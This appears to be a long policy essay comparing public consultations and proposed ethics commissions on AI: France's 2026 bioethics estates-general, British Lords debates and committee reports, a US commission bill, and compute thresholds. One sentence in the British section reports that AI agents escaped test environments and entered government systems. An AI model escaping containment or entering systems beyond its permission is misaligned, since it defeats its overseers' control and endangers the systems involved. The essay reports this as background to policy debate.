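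They also maintain that the public can handle highly technical questions of global policy. The French convention on the end of life partly supports this claim, since its members mastered a difficult subject, but they had 27 days and a single parliament to address. An international panel would have no parliament to turn its conclusions into law. A promise from officials to consider what citizens say is also weaker than France's legal duty to consult before a bioethics reform, and the French majority got around that duty in 2013.

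### Letting AI summarise what people say

Organisers of public deliberation have had to choose between the depth of a small panel and the reach of an open consultation. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that AI could ease this trade-off. Language models can sort and summarise thousands of written contributions, translate between participants and explain technical documents in plain words.

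Some governments already use such tools. California's programme, Engaged California, first asked residents how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use plan. These tools are attractive because they could help process large consultations. In 2018 the CCNE needed a contractor to work through nearly 65,000 contributions to its website.

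But a summary can hide the minority concerns and disagreements that a consultation is supposed to find. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. Software might put those 200 under a heading like "community impact", where no official would notice them. It might also report broad agreement on improving health care in a region where people were divided between rural clinics and city hospitals. Participants could not easily detect these errors, because few would see the other contributions.

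The CCNE's contractor partly addressed the first problem by ignoring how often each argument appeared, but somebody still had to recognise that a rare argument was different. Weinberg proposes showing participants how the software classified their contributions and letting them object. Independent testers should also check that a tool preserves unusual and dissenting views about as well as human analysts do, and governments should not use one that fails.

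Weinberg also worries that a few private companies, including the large AI developers, control most of these tools. This is awkward for any consultation, especially one about AI. If a government asked the public how strictly to regulate a developer and used that developer's model to summarise the answers, critics would have good reason to distrust the result even if the summary were accurate.

The essay relies on examples and argument, and Weinberg concedes that early evidence on using AI to include more people is mixed. To find out whether deliberation changes people's views, researchers have to compare participants with similar people who did not take part, because news can change the views of both groups. This is especially important with AI, where a new model or a serious accident could shift opinion halfway through a panel's work. To test a summarising tool, researchers could have human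 analysts summarise the same contributions, then ask participants which summary represents them better without revealing the source of either.

### Laws, releases and rules

The duty to inform patients in France's 2021 bioethics law is still the best example of a public consultation on AI leading to law, although European data protection rules also favoured such a duty. The 2018 estates-general had an advantage over the CNPEN and the British Centre because the government was going to present a bioethics bill whatever the participants said. The public and the institutions that gave evidence only had to get a clause into it, whereas an AI council with no bill in prospect must first persuade ministers to legislate.

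Companies and, to a limited extent, governments still make the decisions about releasing models. Anthropic and OpenAI asked people how a model should behave, which assumes that somebody will release it. The CNPEN recommended publishing safety tests alongside each new model, but had no authority to delay a release if a company refused to publish them.

Public input has most directly affected AI companies' own rules, because a company can change them without a parliamentary vote. The company can reverse those changes just as easily, but it cannot repeal a law, which takes years longer to make.

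## France, 2026: AI in the third national bioethics consultation

The CCNE ran the third estates-general of bioethics from 21 January to 25 May 2026. It was France's next public consultation on AI ahead of an expected law. The ten subjects the council chose included digital technology and AI in health, which the public had last discussed at an estates-general before chatbots were widely used.

### Who took part

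The council contacted about 180 organisations and held 118 hearings. Regional ethics centres organised the roughly 330 local events, which drew about 20,000 people. The council counts written summaries of only 258 of these events.

Unlike in 2018, the consultation had no website where people could vote on proposals. People could write in by email or through the council's site, and a little over 350 did. The council also worked with an opinion app called POL. CCNE's *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026), a press kit, describes a series of polls that the app's users answered over 21 weeks. These polls are in tension with the council's insistence that the estates-general is not a poll. The synthesis report mentions several thousand contributions from the app, but its chapter on AI gives no results from them.

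The council warns in the press kit that the participants do not represent the population. In the synthesis report, it puts an asterisk beside many of its statements about what participants thought as a reminder. But a deputy or journalist who quotes one of these statements will probably leave out the asterisk.

The regional meetings on AI show why the warning matters. The thirty meetings had 2,151 participants. The regional centres also report nine student events on digital technology and AI, with 969 participants. If the larger figure includes the smaller one, students made up about 45 per cent of the participants. Most of the student events on all subjects were for future health professionals, who have their own reasons to care whether software will replace a doctor's judgement.

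It is also hard to tell whether anyone thought the process unfair. In 2018 an outside ombudsman received 152 complaints. In 2026 a monitoring committee under the council's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, steered the consultation and reported that nobody had contacted it about problems with the events. Its members came from the council, the regional centres and Inserm's ethics committee, and people may be less inclined to complain to the organisers than to an outsider.

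### Where the attention went

Procreation dominated the hearings, as it had the website in 2018. The table shows, for each subject, the share of organisations that raised it and the number of regional events on it that have a written summary.

| Subject | Organisations that raised it | Regional events |
|---|---|---|
| Procreation | 47% | 41 |
| Genetics | 29% | 28 |
| Prevention | 23% | 32 |
| Restraint in medicine | 21% | 50 |
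| Digital technology and AI | 19% | 30 |
| Environment and climate | 18% | 18 |
| Organ donation and transplants | 12% | 38 |
| Stem cells and organoids | 6% | 2 |
| Neuroscience | 4% | 10 |
| Health in the overseas territories | 4% | 9 |

There were also thirty regional meetings on AI in 2018, out of 271. AI's share of the debate therefore hardly changed in eight years, even though ChatGPT appeared during that time. One likely reason is that organisations ask for a hearing when they want a particular clause changed, and the bioethics law has many clauses on reproduction and very few on algorithms.

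The citizens' committee did not deal with AI. Its thirty members, all from mainland France, had two questions to answer. One was whether the law should let people buy genetic tests freely, for medical purposes or to learn about their origins. The other was how far doctors should go in treating patients, an issue the council calls "fair care" (*le juste soin*).

The committee proposed allowing tests for family history, at the buyer's expense, but not tests for medical information. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council, which ran the committee, took the same position in its own opinion in April. The council may not have influenced the members, but the fact that it had a view makes this harder to believe. On fair care, the members wanted doctors to fit treatment to each patient's needs.

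Only the committee asked people with no special expertise to spend nine days on a subject and then write recommendations. On AI, the council therefore had comments from people at single meetings and submissions from organisations, but nothing from a group that had studied the subject and had to agree on an answer. Giovanna Marsico, the committee's independent guarantor, called the experiment a significant advance that was still under construction. She works on ethics for the government's digital health department, so the organisers are very unlikely to have overlooked AI as a possible question.

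### What people accepted

Participants in the regional meetings mostly welcomed AI in medicine. They expected faster and more accurate diagnosis, and thought software could compensate for doctors who were tired or short of time. Some also thought a machine might be less likely to judge a patient by a stereotype. Others worried about biased data. One of the religious and philosophical groups at the hearings pointed out that doctors still diagnose some problems less well in women, older people and people from immigrant families. Software that learns from those patients' records can repeat the mistakes. A biased system might still be fairer than a particular doctor, but both would have to be tested to establish that.

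People were more comfortable with AI that helps to run the health system than with AI in the consulting room. Their greatest fear was that care would become less human, with less listening and less trust. They were especially wary of chatbots for mental health. Secondary-school pupils shared this concern, and those who had used such chatbots felt it most strongly. They said that a chatbot can seem safe and supportive while making distress worse. Their testimony is more useful evidence than general unease about machines because it comes from people who have used the chatbots.

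The regional centre for Provence and Corsica also held workshops with the data protection authority for people aged 10 to 25. Participants talked about subjects well beyond medicine, including losing the habit of thinking for themselves, depending on digital tools, and seeing violent material chosen by an algorithm. Several wanted clearer algorithms and safer online spaces for minors, and some wanted to ban certain uses of AI or social media for the youngest.

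### Human control and consent

Nearly everyone agreed that people must keep strict control of medical decisions and that AI should not replace health professionals. A dissenting minority, notably among medical students, thought AI might transform medical practice rather than just assist it. Some participants suspected that governments would use software to hide a shortage of doctors.

Some associations wanted the law to state a principle of "technological non-substitution", under which a human would remain responsible for every medical decision. Others feared that doctors would end up carrying out a machine's instructions, and asked for regular checks on whether professionals had become dependent or passive. Several reported that more patients were receiving the results of scans and other examinations without a professional having reread them.

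The synthesis report asks, in the list of lessons at the end of its AI chapter, whether human control is realistic when the technology changes so quickly. It suggests that the real issue may be training professionals and the public to use AI critically. The report is right to doubt that control is easy, since a doctor who accepts almost every suggestion from a program is only nominally in control. But training does not solve that problem, because even a well-trained doctor may lack the time to check a result or any way to see how the program reached it. The associations' proposal for regular checks is better because it would at least show whether people were really in control.

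This was an odd place to question the participants' main demand, because the council presents the synthesis report as a neutral account. Earlier, the chapter also states that refusing digital technology and AI in health because of their risks would be unethical, since patients already benefit. Most participants would probably agree, but this is still a position, and it makes the debate about how to use AI in medicine before anyone has argued whether to use it for a given purpose.

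The clearest demand for a new rule concerned consent. Since 2021, health professionals have had to tell patients when they use certain AI devices, but they do not need separate consent. Many participants thought explicit consent was essential. Others doubted that it would mean much if patients did not understand what the system was for or how it worked. One institution proposed a right to a decision made without AI, which patients could invoke when the situation justified it. This would give patients more than a consent requirement would, provided that the hospital still had someone able to make the decision unaided.

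The 2021 duty also has a gap that chatbots have made more obvious. It applies only when a professional chooses to use a medical device, so it does not cover a teenager at home who asks a general chatbot about depression, the use that worried pupils most.

### Data, companies and inequality

Participants in every debate raised the protection of health data. They feared hacking and commercial use, and worried that French medicine would depend on private technology companies, some of them outside Europe. Deputies raised similar concerns when they questioned Delfraissy on 24 June, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-François Delfraissy* (2026). The Socialist Arnaud Simion asked who collects, analyses and profits from health data. The Green deputy Marie-Charlotte Garin pointed to recent leaks of the medical data of millions of people in France.

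The institutions at the hearings described a more everyday loss of control. Patients can see their records on the state's online health platform, but they cannot delete information others entered or hide it from their regular doctor. Some might want to remove the record of an old episode that no longer affects their health.

Most participants thought digital technology and AI would widen health inequalities, though some hoped they would narrow them in areas with few doctors. France Assos Santé, a federation of patients' associations, estimates that 16 million people in France have difficulty with digital tools. Hospitals also differ in what equipment they can afford. Participants feared that remote consultations would become the norm for people with no doctor nearby, while others continued to see one in person.

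A dispute about skin cancer shows how hard it is to separate concern for patients from professional interest. Companies now offer AI skin-imaging devices to pharmacists and other professionals who are not dermatologists. A learned society objected that most studies of these devices use standardised images, and that the devices usually examine one mark instead of the whole skin. It said some patients were being sent for surgery without a dermatologist checking the result. It wanted only dermatologists, and the centres where they work, to be allowed to buy systems that map the skin. The medical objection is serious, but the remedy would also protect dermatologists from competition. A citizens' panel would have been well placed to weigh it against the long waits that lead patients to use these devices.

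### Opinion 153

Delfraissy had promised the deputies an opinion in November that would take positions and guide Parliament. The CCNE published Opinion 153, "Bioethical questions for future generations", in early December. In presenting it, the CCNE gave two main directions for the future law: to keep questioning scientific progress, and to begin thinking about what determines people's health.

Under the second of these, the council lists digital tools and AI alongside climate, the environment, food and financial constraints as factors that affect the health of present and future generations. It wants France to assess the risks of these factors and invest in prevention, which it thinks the country has neglected.

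At the regional meetings, most participants mainly discussed AI as a tool used by doctors, and wanted rules on control, consent and data. The opinion takes a broader approach, treating AI more like an exposure that can affect people's health whether or not they see a doctor. This approach is closer to the worries of the 10- to 25-year-olds in the workshops. It also makes more of the problem a matter for public policy, since doctors can't do much about a product that millions of people use at home.

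The approach seems to have come more from the council than from the public. In June, before the synthesis report came out, Delfraissy told deputies that the council wanted its opinion to look at health as a whole, including the environment. The council had itself added prevention and restraint in medicine to the agenda. An ethics council is entitled to develop its own view after listening, and this view usefully covers uses of AI that the 2021 law missed. But it would be wrong to present it as the participants' conclusion.

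In the medical press, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Autoconservation ovocytaire, DPI-A, GPA…* led with egg freezing, the testing of IVF embryos for abnormal chromosome numbers, and surrogacy, rather than AI.

The early criticism also concerned reproduction. Gènéthique's *Après les Etats généraux de la bioéthique, le CCNE rend son avis* (2026) attacked the thinking behind the opinion as unfinished and its recommendations as inconsistent with the council's duty to take a long view. Gènéthique is a bioethics news site founded by the Fondation Jérôme Lejeune, which opposes embryo research. The site has a section on AI but filed this article under prenatal and embryo testing, embryos, and assisted reproduction.

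Thibault Bazin, a deputy from the conservative Droite républicaine group, had raised a related objection in June. He asked why ethical risks the council had identified seemed to shrink as public demand grew, even though the ethical issues had not changed. The council did change its position on egg freezing in 2018 and on assisted dying in 2022. Reviewing the law regularly would have little point if the council could never change its mind, but Bazin was right to expect reasons other than public demand when it does.

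### Frontier AI and the council's remit

The consultation treated AI as a question about care. The synthesis report's chapter on AI names ChatGPT, Mistral and Claude, and notes that their output gives the appearance of independent reasoning. Neither the chapter nor the council's presentation of Opinion 153 discusses superintelligence or who should decide whether a company may release a more capable model.

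The phrase "loss of control" appears in the chapter. In debates about frontier AI, it usually refers to a system that people can no longer correct or stop, but participants in the estates-general meant that doctors and patients might become dependent on AI, or that people might lose control of their medical records. The chapter's widest view of AI is in a short reference to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on the subject, published the day the consultation closed, in which he called for people to "disarm" AI.

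The council's legal remit explains much of this. In an Assemblée nationale document, Parliament's science office, OPECST, notes that the duty to consult covers only ethical problems raised by progress in biology, medicine and health. The 2021 law widened the council's own work to include the health consequences of progress in any other field. The CCNE can therefore consider AI where it affects health, but it has no general mandate over AI.

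That wording is broader than it looks. An AI model that helped someone make a dangerous virus would obviously affect health. The council includes pesticides and climate change in bioethics, so it could also have asked how the public wanted to guard against such a model. It chose the subjects itself, so the law cannot be the only reason it did not ask.

There were practical reasons not to go further, however. The bioethics law mainly regulates medicine and research on the human body, so a rule on releasing general-purpose models would fit badly in it. The European Union's AI Act already covers those models, which limits what France can do alone. The digital ethics committee, the CCNEN, shares responsibility with the CCNE for AI that affects health and handles other digital questions itself. Frontier AI therefore falls mainly to the CCNEN, which has no equivalent of the estates-general, no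 duty to consult the public before a reform, and no law with a review date to work towards.

Even a subject within the remit may be left out of the bill. In April the two councils jointly recommended legal limits on devices that connect the brain to a computer. Two months later, Delfraissy told deputies that people had debated these devices during the estates-general but that the next bioethics law would not cover them.

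### The next bioethics law

Parliament must re-examine the 2021 law by August 2028, seven years after its enactment. The law also required OPECST to evaluate it within four years. OPECST published the summary of its evaluation, *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2026), in June 2026, about ten months after that deadline.

Several deputies at the June hearing spoke of a new law in 2028. Alliance VITA's *Bioethics Convention opening in January 2026* (2025) likewise said a revision would not take effect before then. Alliance VITA campaigns against abortion and euthanasia, but its estimate matches the legal timetable. France will hold a presidential election in 2027, so the people who write the bill may not be those who received the council's advice.

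On 4 December the president's office announced that Emmanuel Macron planned to appoint the neurobiologist Hervé Chneiweiss to lead the council. Gènéthique's *Hervé Chneiweiss, prochain président du CCNE* (2026) describes the choice as one of continuity. OPECST has recommended returning to four-year terms for council members, because each round of appointments takes months and delays the council's work.

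Delfraissy told the deputies that he had once doubted the system of passing a bioethics law every seven years. He now supports it, because the hardest questions involve several subjects and the process gives Parliament the views of citizens, experts and the council together. That is a good argument for reviewing reproduction and genetics in one law, but it is less convincing for AI, which changes much faster than the law does. Parliament finished all three previous reviews two to five years late. If this one is as late as the last, new rules on AI in care will arrive in 2031 and will be based on public comments about chatbots from spring 2026.

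## London and Washington, 2026: proposals for an ethics commission on AI

French law guarantees that the public will discuss AI in health again. Britain and the United States have no such guarantee, so anyone who wants an ethics body for AI there must first persuade a government or legislature to create one.

### Verity Harding's argument from investment

Two people named Harding have argued for the Warnock model. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, raised it in Parliament, and Verity Harding had made the case earlier in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*, she was the first global head of public policy at Google DeepMind and now directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics.

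Verity Harding argues against the common belief that regulation kills innovation. In her view, the Warnock inquiry gave Britain political, moral and legal clarity about embryos, which encouraged investment and helped a life sciences industry grow. About 400,000 IVF babies have since been born in the country.

The 1990 Act probably helped embryo research, because investors are reluctant to fund work that Parliament may soon ban, and the Act removed the threat that the Commons vote of 1985 had created. But the number of IVF births is weak evidence of this. Britain's 400,000 are two or three per cent of the estimated 13 to 17 million worldwide, and American clinics expanded without a national licensing law. Showing that the rules attracted money would require comparing investment in countries that legislated early with investment in countries that didn't.

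The argument appeals to people who would not normally ask for regulation. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained on 8 January 2026 that AI companies had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed rules while the government put off publishing any (Hansard). But a commission promoted mainly as a way to help industry grow will be in a difficult position when it concludes that companies should not build something profitable.

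The BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding* summarises an interview in which Harding discusses how British IVF regulation became a gold standard by "depoliticizing the technology". The issue was kept out of party politics, since MPs had a free vote, but getting from the report to the Act took six years of campaigning, petitions and parliamentary manoeuvres. Harding also thinks the nuclear arms race is a harmful comparison for AI, because people who believe they are in such a race will do anything to win it.

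### Three exchanges in the House of Lords

Baroness Harding first proposed her commission on 8 January, in a short debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. She said she understood the resistance to legislation and the fear that technologists would go elsewhere. She answered that Britain had faced a global technology before that offered great opportunities and caused great fear, and that Warnock had managed "to settle public opinion on what ought to be done". She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to build a social and moral framework for AI, and then a legal one.

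Harding draws a mostly fair distinction between what models do, which the government's AI Security Institute studies, and what they should do. The institute looks for dangerous capabilities, and its alignment project will distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI systems reliable and obedient to human instructions. Even if that research succeeds completely, somebody will still have to decide which instructions a model should refuse. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservative front bench, similarly said that everybody knew AI had to be aligned with society's goals, but nobody knew what that meant in practice or how to turn it into rules. He thought the institute was well placed to work on this, whereas Harding wanted people from other disciplines.

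The minister, Lord Leong, described the institute's tests and the government's investments but did not respond to the idea of a commission. He had promised to write to peers whose questions he could not cover. In his summing-up he said the true danger lay in "failing to think enough", which also summarises Harding's case.

She tried again on 26 January, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligence. This time she asked for a commission specifically on ethical frameworks for superintelligence. According to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the institute studied the science and implications of AI and worked with other research institutes on some of its social and economic effects. Lloyd added that this approach was "bearing great fruit". But research into how AI will change employment,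 for example, doesn't establish which changes a country ought to accept. Lloyd neither rejected the commission nor agreed to consider it.

Three days later Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence. He repeated Harding's account of Warnock and said that settling society's concerns had given Britain a competitive advantage in embryo research and fertility care. He thought leading on superintelligence could bring a similar advantage. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, welcomed the example and said that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier, "but sadly it has not been followed" (Hansard, 2026).

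Hunt admired Warnock for considering the moral question before the technology arrived, at a time when embryos could survive in the laboratory for only two days. Hunt's figure is too low, since scientists could keep embryos alive for about a week. Hunt is also right about the timing only for the 14-day limit. Doctors were already performing IVF when the government set up the inquiry, and Louise Brown, the first baby born through it, was nearly four.

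Lord Tarassenko gave the most specific support. In a speech reproduced in the blogger lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, he called a moratorium unenforceable and backed Harding's commission instead. Hunt had cited Warnock as a reason for Britain to lead the world towards a moratorium, so he and Tarassenko used the same precedent to argue for rival policies. Warnock's inquiry can support either policy because it produced both a permission and a prohibition.

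Tarassenko suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, could facilitate the commission, which would consult a range of experts. As examples, he gave the four people he had mentioned in his speech, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Westminster Brief). They are useful witnesses because they disagree about how close superintelligence is. But all four built their careers on AI, and two run companies that the commission's advice would affect, whereas Warnock had no stake in IVF. Tarassenko had only four minutes to speak, and he was discussing whom to consult, not who should sit on the commission. Still, neither he nor Harding proposed a way to hear from the public.

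He also wanted the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI, including whether to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing and compel companies to open their models for testing, which they now do by voluntary agreement. The consultation would address legal follow-through, which an ethics commission could not provide by itself.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, did not think Britain should hold back. He worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first than about the West building it. Verity Harding warns about this arms-race reasoning, and a commission would have to answer it, because a rule that binds only British laboratories would not stop North Korea or al-Qaeda.

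Lloyd's closing speech mentioned neither Warnock nor the commission. She said existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use, and she would not speculate about legislation. She also said that boosting public trust in AI was "vital to AI adoption". A government that wants public trust mainly so that people will use a product has less reason to ask the public whether that product should exist.

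The campaign group ControlAI had supported Lord Fairfax, who opened the first debate, and Hunt, who opened the third. Clement-Jones described the group's proposals, which include a licensing system for advanced AI and a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. He said that more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties backed its campaign. Licensing is the part of the British embryo law that Harding left out of the request.

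### What followed in Britain

The initiatives that followed dealt with rules and risks instead of conducting the broad ethical inquiry Verity Harding had proposed. The medicines regulator set up the closest in name, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported on 10 September 2026. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) welcomed the commission for rejecting a false choice between regulation and innovation, which Harding also rejects. But the commission covered only healthcare, and did not address general-purpose models outside medicine.

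Four days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many regulators deal with some of the harms but that no single body co-ordinates them. The report focused on existing uses of AI, such as profiling prisoners and scanning faces in public places. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm, and complained that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. This directly challenges the policy of regulating AI at the point of use, which ministers had defended in all three Lords exchanges.

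More than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Enoch Powell's bill on embryos had a large majority in 1985 and still failed for lack of parliamentary time, so a backbencher's bill that ministers oppose has poor prospects.

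Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October ministers wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety but were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. An ethics commission might have helped them choose the risks, because deciding which ones matter most is partly a moral judgement.

In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up that question in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in the regulation of AI. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks. Others include the lack of legal powers to access models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of a power to stop. The committee wrote after AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered government systems, and it argued that people would not adopt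 AI they did not trust. Its eleven members are MPs from three parties. They can question ministers about their recommendations long after publication, which Warnock's committee could not do once it had disbanded.

On 30 November Burnham answered one of the questions about what AI should do. Speaking to the committee of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, he said that nations must urgently rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Few people would object to this, but it is difficult to decide what counts as control. It might mean that a person approves every important action, or only that somebody can switch the system off, and a company could satisfy the second rule while breaking the first. A commission could usefully work on that definition.

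### The American bill

In July 2026 two US senators, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Raphael Warnock, introduced the Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act. Warnock's surname is a coincidence, and the bill does not mention Mary Warnock or her inquiry. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*, the sponsors argue that the federal government has no dedicated forum for the ethical questions raised by AI and other new technologies. The last presidential bioethics council closed in 2017.

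The US Senate's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* would create a United States Commission on Human Dignity with 17 members. The president would appoint five. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would appoint four each, choosing two of them from the minority leader's recommendations. The chairs and senior minority members of two congressional committees would appoint the other four. Cruz chairs one of those committees, so he could expect to choose a member if he still held the post.

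The sponsors promise members from across the political spectrum, but the seats would not be evenly divided. The twelve members chosen in Congress would split six to six between the parties, whichever party had the majority. If the president also chose political allies, the president's party would have eleven seats and the other party six. Nine members make a quorum, so the eleven could meet and elect a chair without anyone from the other party.

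The bill otherwise avoids several mistakes of earlier commissions. In the 1980s Congress took two and a half years to appoint a bioethics committee, which then collapsed over the choice of a chairman. This bill allows 180 days for appointments, and a seat left empty after that would not affect the commission's powers. Nobody could remove a member without cause, so a president could not dismiss a dissenter partway through a five-year term. The chair could not control the budget without a vote of the members, and any member could publish a dissent in the annual report.

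The commission would study the bioethical implications of robotics, AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and new clinical technologies. It would watch federal programmes and proposed regulations for threats to human dignity, draw up principles, and hold public hearings. Besides its annual report, it could issue opinions on particular subjects, and two congressional committees could ask it to evaluate an existing policy. Federal agencies would have to give it information on request but companies would not, which is a serious weakness because private developers know most about the most capable models.

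Members would have to be experts in fields such as philosophy, religion, civil rights, science or law. "Affected members of the public" could testify at hearings, but the bill does not provide for a citizens' panel, survey or open consultation. Hearings suit people who already know that a policy affects them and can describe how. They would reveal much less about what everyone else would conclude after studying the subject.

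The most unusual part of the bill is its philosophy. The commission would have to defend human dignity and encourage humility about "technological mastery over human nature". The bill describes each person as unique, "embodied" and both rational and moral by nature, with a dignity that does not depend on "capability or condition".

Mary Warnock's committee was asked to consider the implications of new science and left to choose its own moral premises, and its members declined to say whether an embryo is a person. The American commission would receive some of its premises in advance. Most people would accept that a disabled person has the same dignity as anyone else, and a shared starting point could save a lot of time. But opponents of embryo research could read the phrase about capability and condition as covering embryos, and the commission's remit includes biotechnology. The word "embodied"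 also seems to rule out dignity for an AI system before the commission has heard any argument on the question. Members who doubted these premises could dissent from a report but could not change the commission's legal duty.

The commission could not issue regulations, compel anyone to act or enforce a law. In 1974 Congress required the health secretary to respond to a commission's advice, but this bill places no such duty on anyone. Adding one would keep the commission advisory. Without it, Congress and the president could ignore the commission's annual report without comment.

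The bill authorises $2 million a year for the financial years 2027 to 2031, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The authorisation ends in September 2031 and the commission would continue until October 2032, so its final year would have no authorised funding. The total of $10 million is modest for a commission covering five fields of technology, given that Canada's royal commission spent about C$28 million on reproductive technologies alone.

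### What would count as strong public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence demands much more of the public than either commission would. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published it in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Baroness Foster told the Lords on 29 January that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed it.

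She described the second condition as public consensus. In the same debate Clement-Jones used the original term, "buy-in", but attached it to a separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The difference matters because a determined minority can prevent a consensus, while buy-in might require only a large majority, though it is unclear how large. In 1990, 65 per cent of the MPs who voted supported embryo research, and in 2023 about 76 per cent of the voting members of the French citizens' convention supported assistance in dying. Mary Warnock's standard was lower than either figure suggests, since she wanted a law that people could live under even if they thought it wrong.

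The Statement does not specify how to measure buy-in. An opinion poll is the cheapest way, and a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. But most respondents would be reacting to a technology they had never studied, and one serious accident could reverse the result. A referendum would include everyone who wanted to vote, though the companies with the most to gain could spend heavily on the campaign. An open online consultation would be the worst choice, because it would measure how well each side had mobilised its supporters.

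A panel chosen by lot, like the French convention, would be too small to show that a whole country agreed, but its members could work out which safeguards they would insist on and why. Organisers could then put those conclusions, with the dissenters' reasons, to a large representative sample. If support held up among people who had read both sides, a parliament would have reasonable grounds for a vote. An independent body would need to run the process and publish the required level of support before the process began, because otherwise people could call any result strong.

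Scientists need to be able to estimate a technology's risks before the public is consulted, because citizens can decide how much risk is worth taking but can't estimate the risk themselves. In the British dialogue on mitochondrial donation, people supported the treatment provided that it was safe enough, and their support would have meant little if scientists had been unable to say whether it was.

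Deciding whose agreement counts would be harder. A superintelligence built in California could affect people in Kenya or France as much as Californians, so an American vote would not show that people elsewhere had accepted it. No existing body could hold a worldwide vote. The signatories could perhaps settle for separate processes in many countries, but they would then have to say whether one country's refusal was enough to keep the ban.

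A ban that lasts until somebody gives approval can become permanent by default, as American IVF researchers found when the government disbanded the ethics board whose review they needed for federal funding. A superintelligence ban would also become permanent if nobody created a procedure for establishing public buy-in. Many signatories might be content with that, but a government that adopted the Statement's wording would be promising the public a decision and would have to say how the public could make it.

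### Mandate, public role and legal force

The table sets out how the proposals differ.

| Proposal | Mandate | Role of the public | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baroness Harding's commission | What advanced AI should do | None specified | Advice, intended to lead to a legal framework |
| Lord Tarassenko's version | The ethics of superintelligence | None specified; the commission would consult experts | Advice, with a separate consultation on legal powers for AI testers |
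| US Commission on Human Dignity | Threats to human dignity from AI and four other fields | Testimony at hearings | Advice that nobody has to answer |
| Statement on Superintelligence | When to lift a ban on superintelligence | Strong support is a condition | None until a government adopts the ban |

Harding's proposal is the easiest to improve because it is the least detailed. Ministers could use the terms of reference to add a citizens' panel and a duty to respond, without waiting for an Act of Parliament. The American bill is much closer to a working institution, with rules for appointments, funding and a closing date. Congress could amend it to add both, but would also have to decide whether members may question the account of human dignity that the bill requires them to defend.

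## Where the comparison with embryo law holds and where it fails

Britain's embryo law had advantages that owed little to Mary Warnock's skill as a chair. Inspectors could check whether researchers kept to the 14-day limit, they knew which laboratories to visit, and work done abroad did not endanger anyone in Britain. AI shares only some of these advantages, so people who want a Warnock inquiry for AI cannot assume that what worked for embryos would work again.

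### Counting days and counting operations

Warnock wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting. The nearest equivalent for AI is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that applies more scrutiny to anyone who exceeds a set value of a measured quantity. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶.

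An inspector could check such a figure with a short calculation. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips perform 10¹⁹ a second and reach 10²⁶ in ten million seconds, or just under four months. The company has to reserve the chips in advance, so a regulator could require an application before training starts.

Compute is only loosely related to what a model can do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the existing thresholds ignore everything that happens after training. A developer can get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that uses these methods.

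Training also becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. France took three and a half years over its last bioethics law. Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed would fall about 47-fold (3³·⁵) in that time. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when the consultation opened would take about 2 × 10²⁴ when the law passed, well below the European threshold. Warnock's civil servants had warned her committee about limits that lose their justification when the technique improves.

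A law could instead set its limit by what a model can do. This is closer to what people worry about but much harder to measure, as Anthropic's reports on the risk of AI automating research show. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the report of February 2026. By then Anthropic's models scored so well on most tests of autonomous work that the company could no longer learn much from them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence was inadequate to establish this. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

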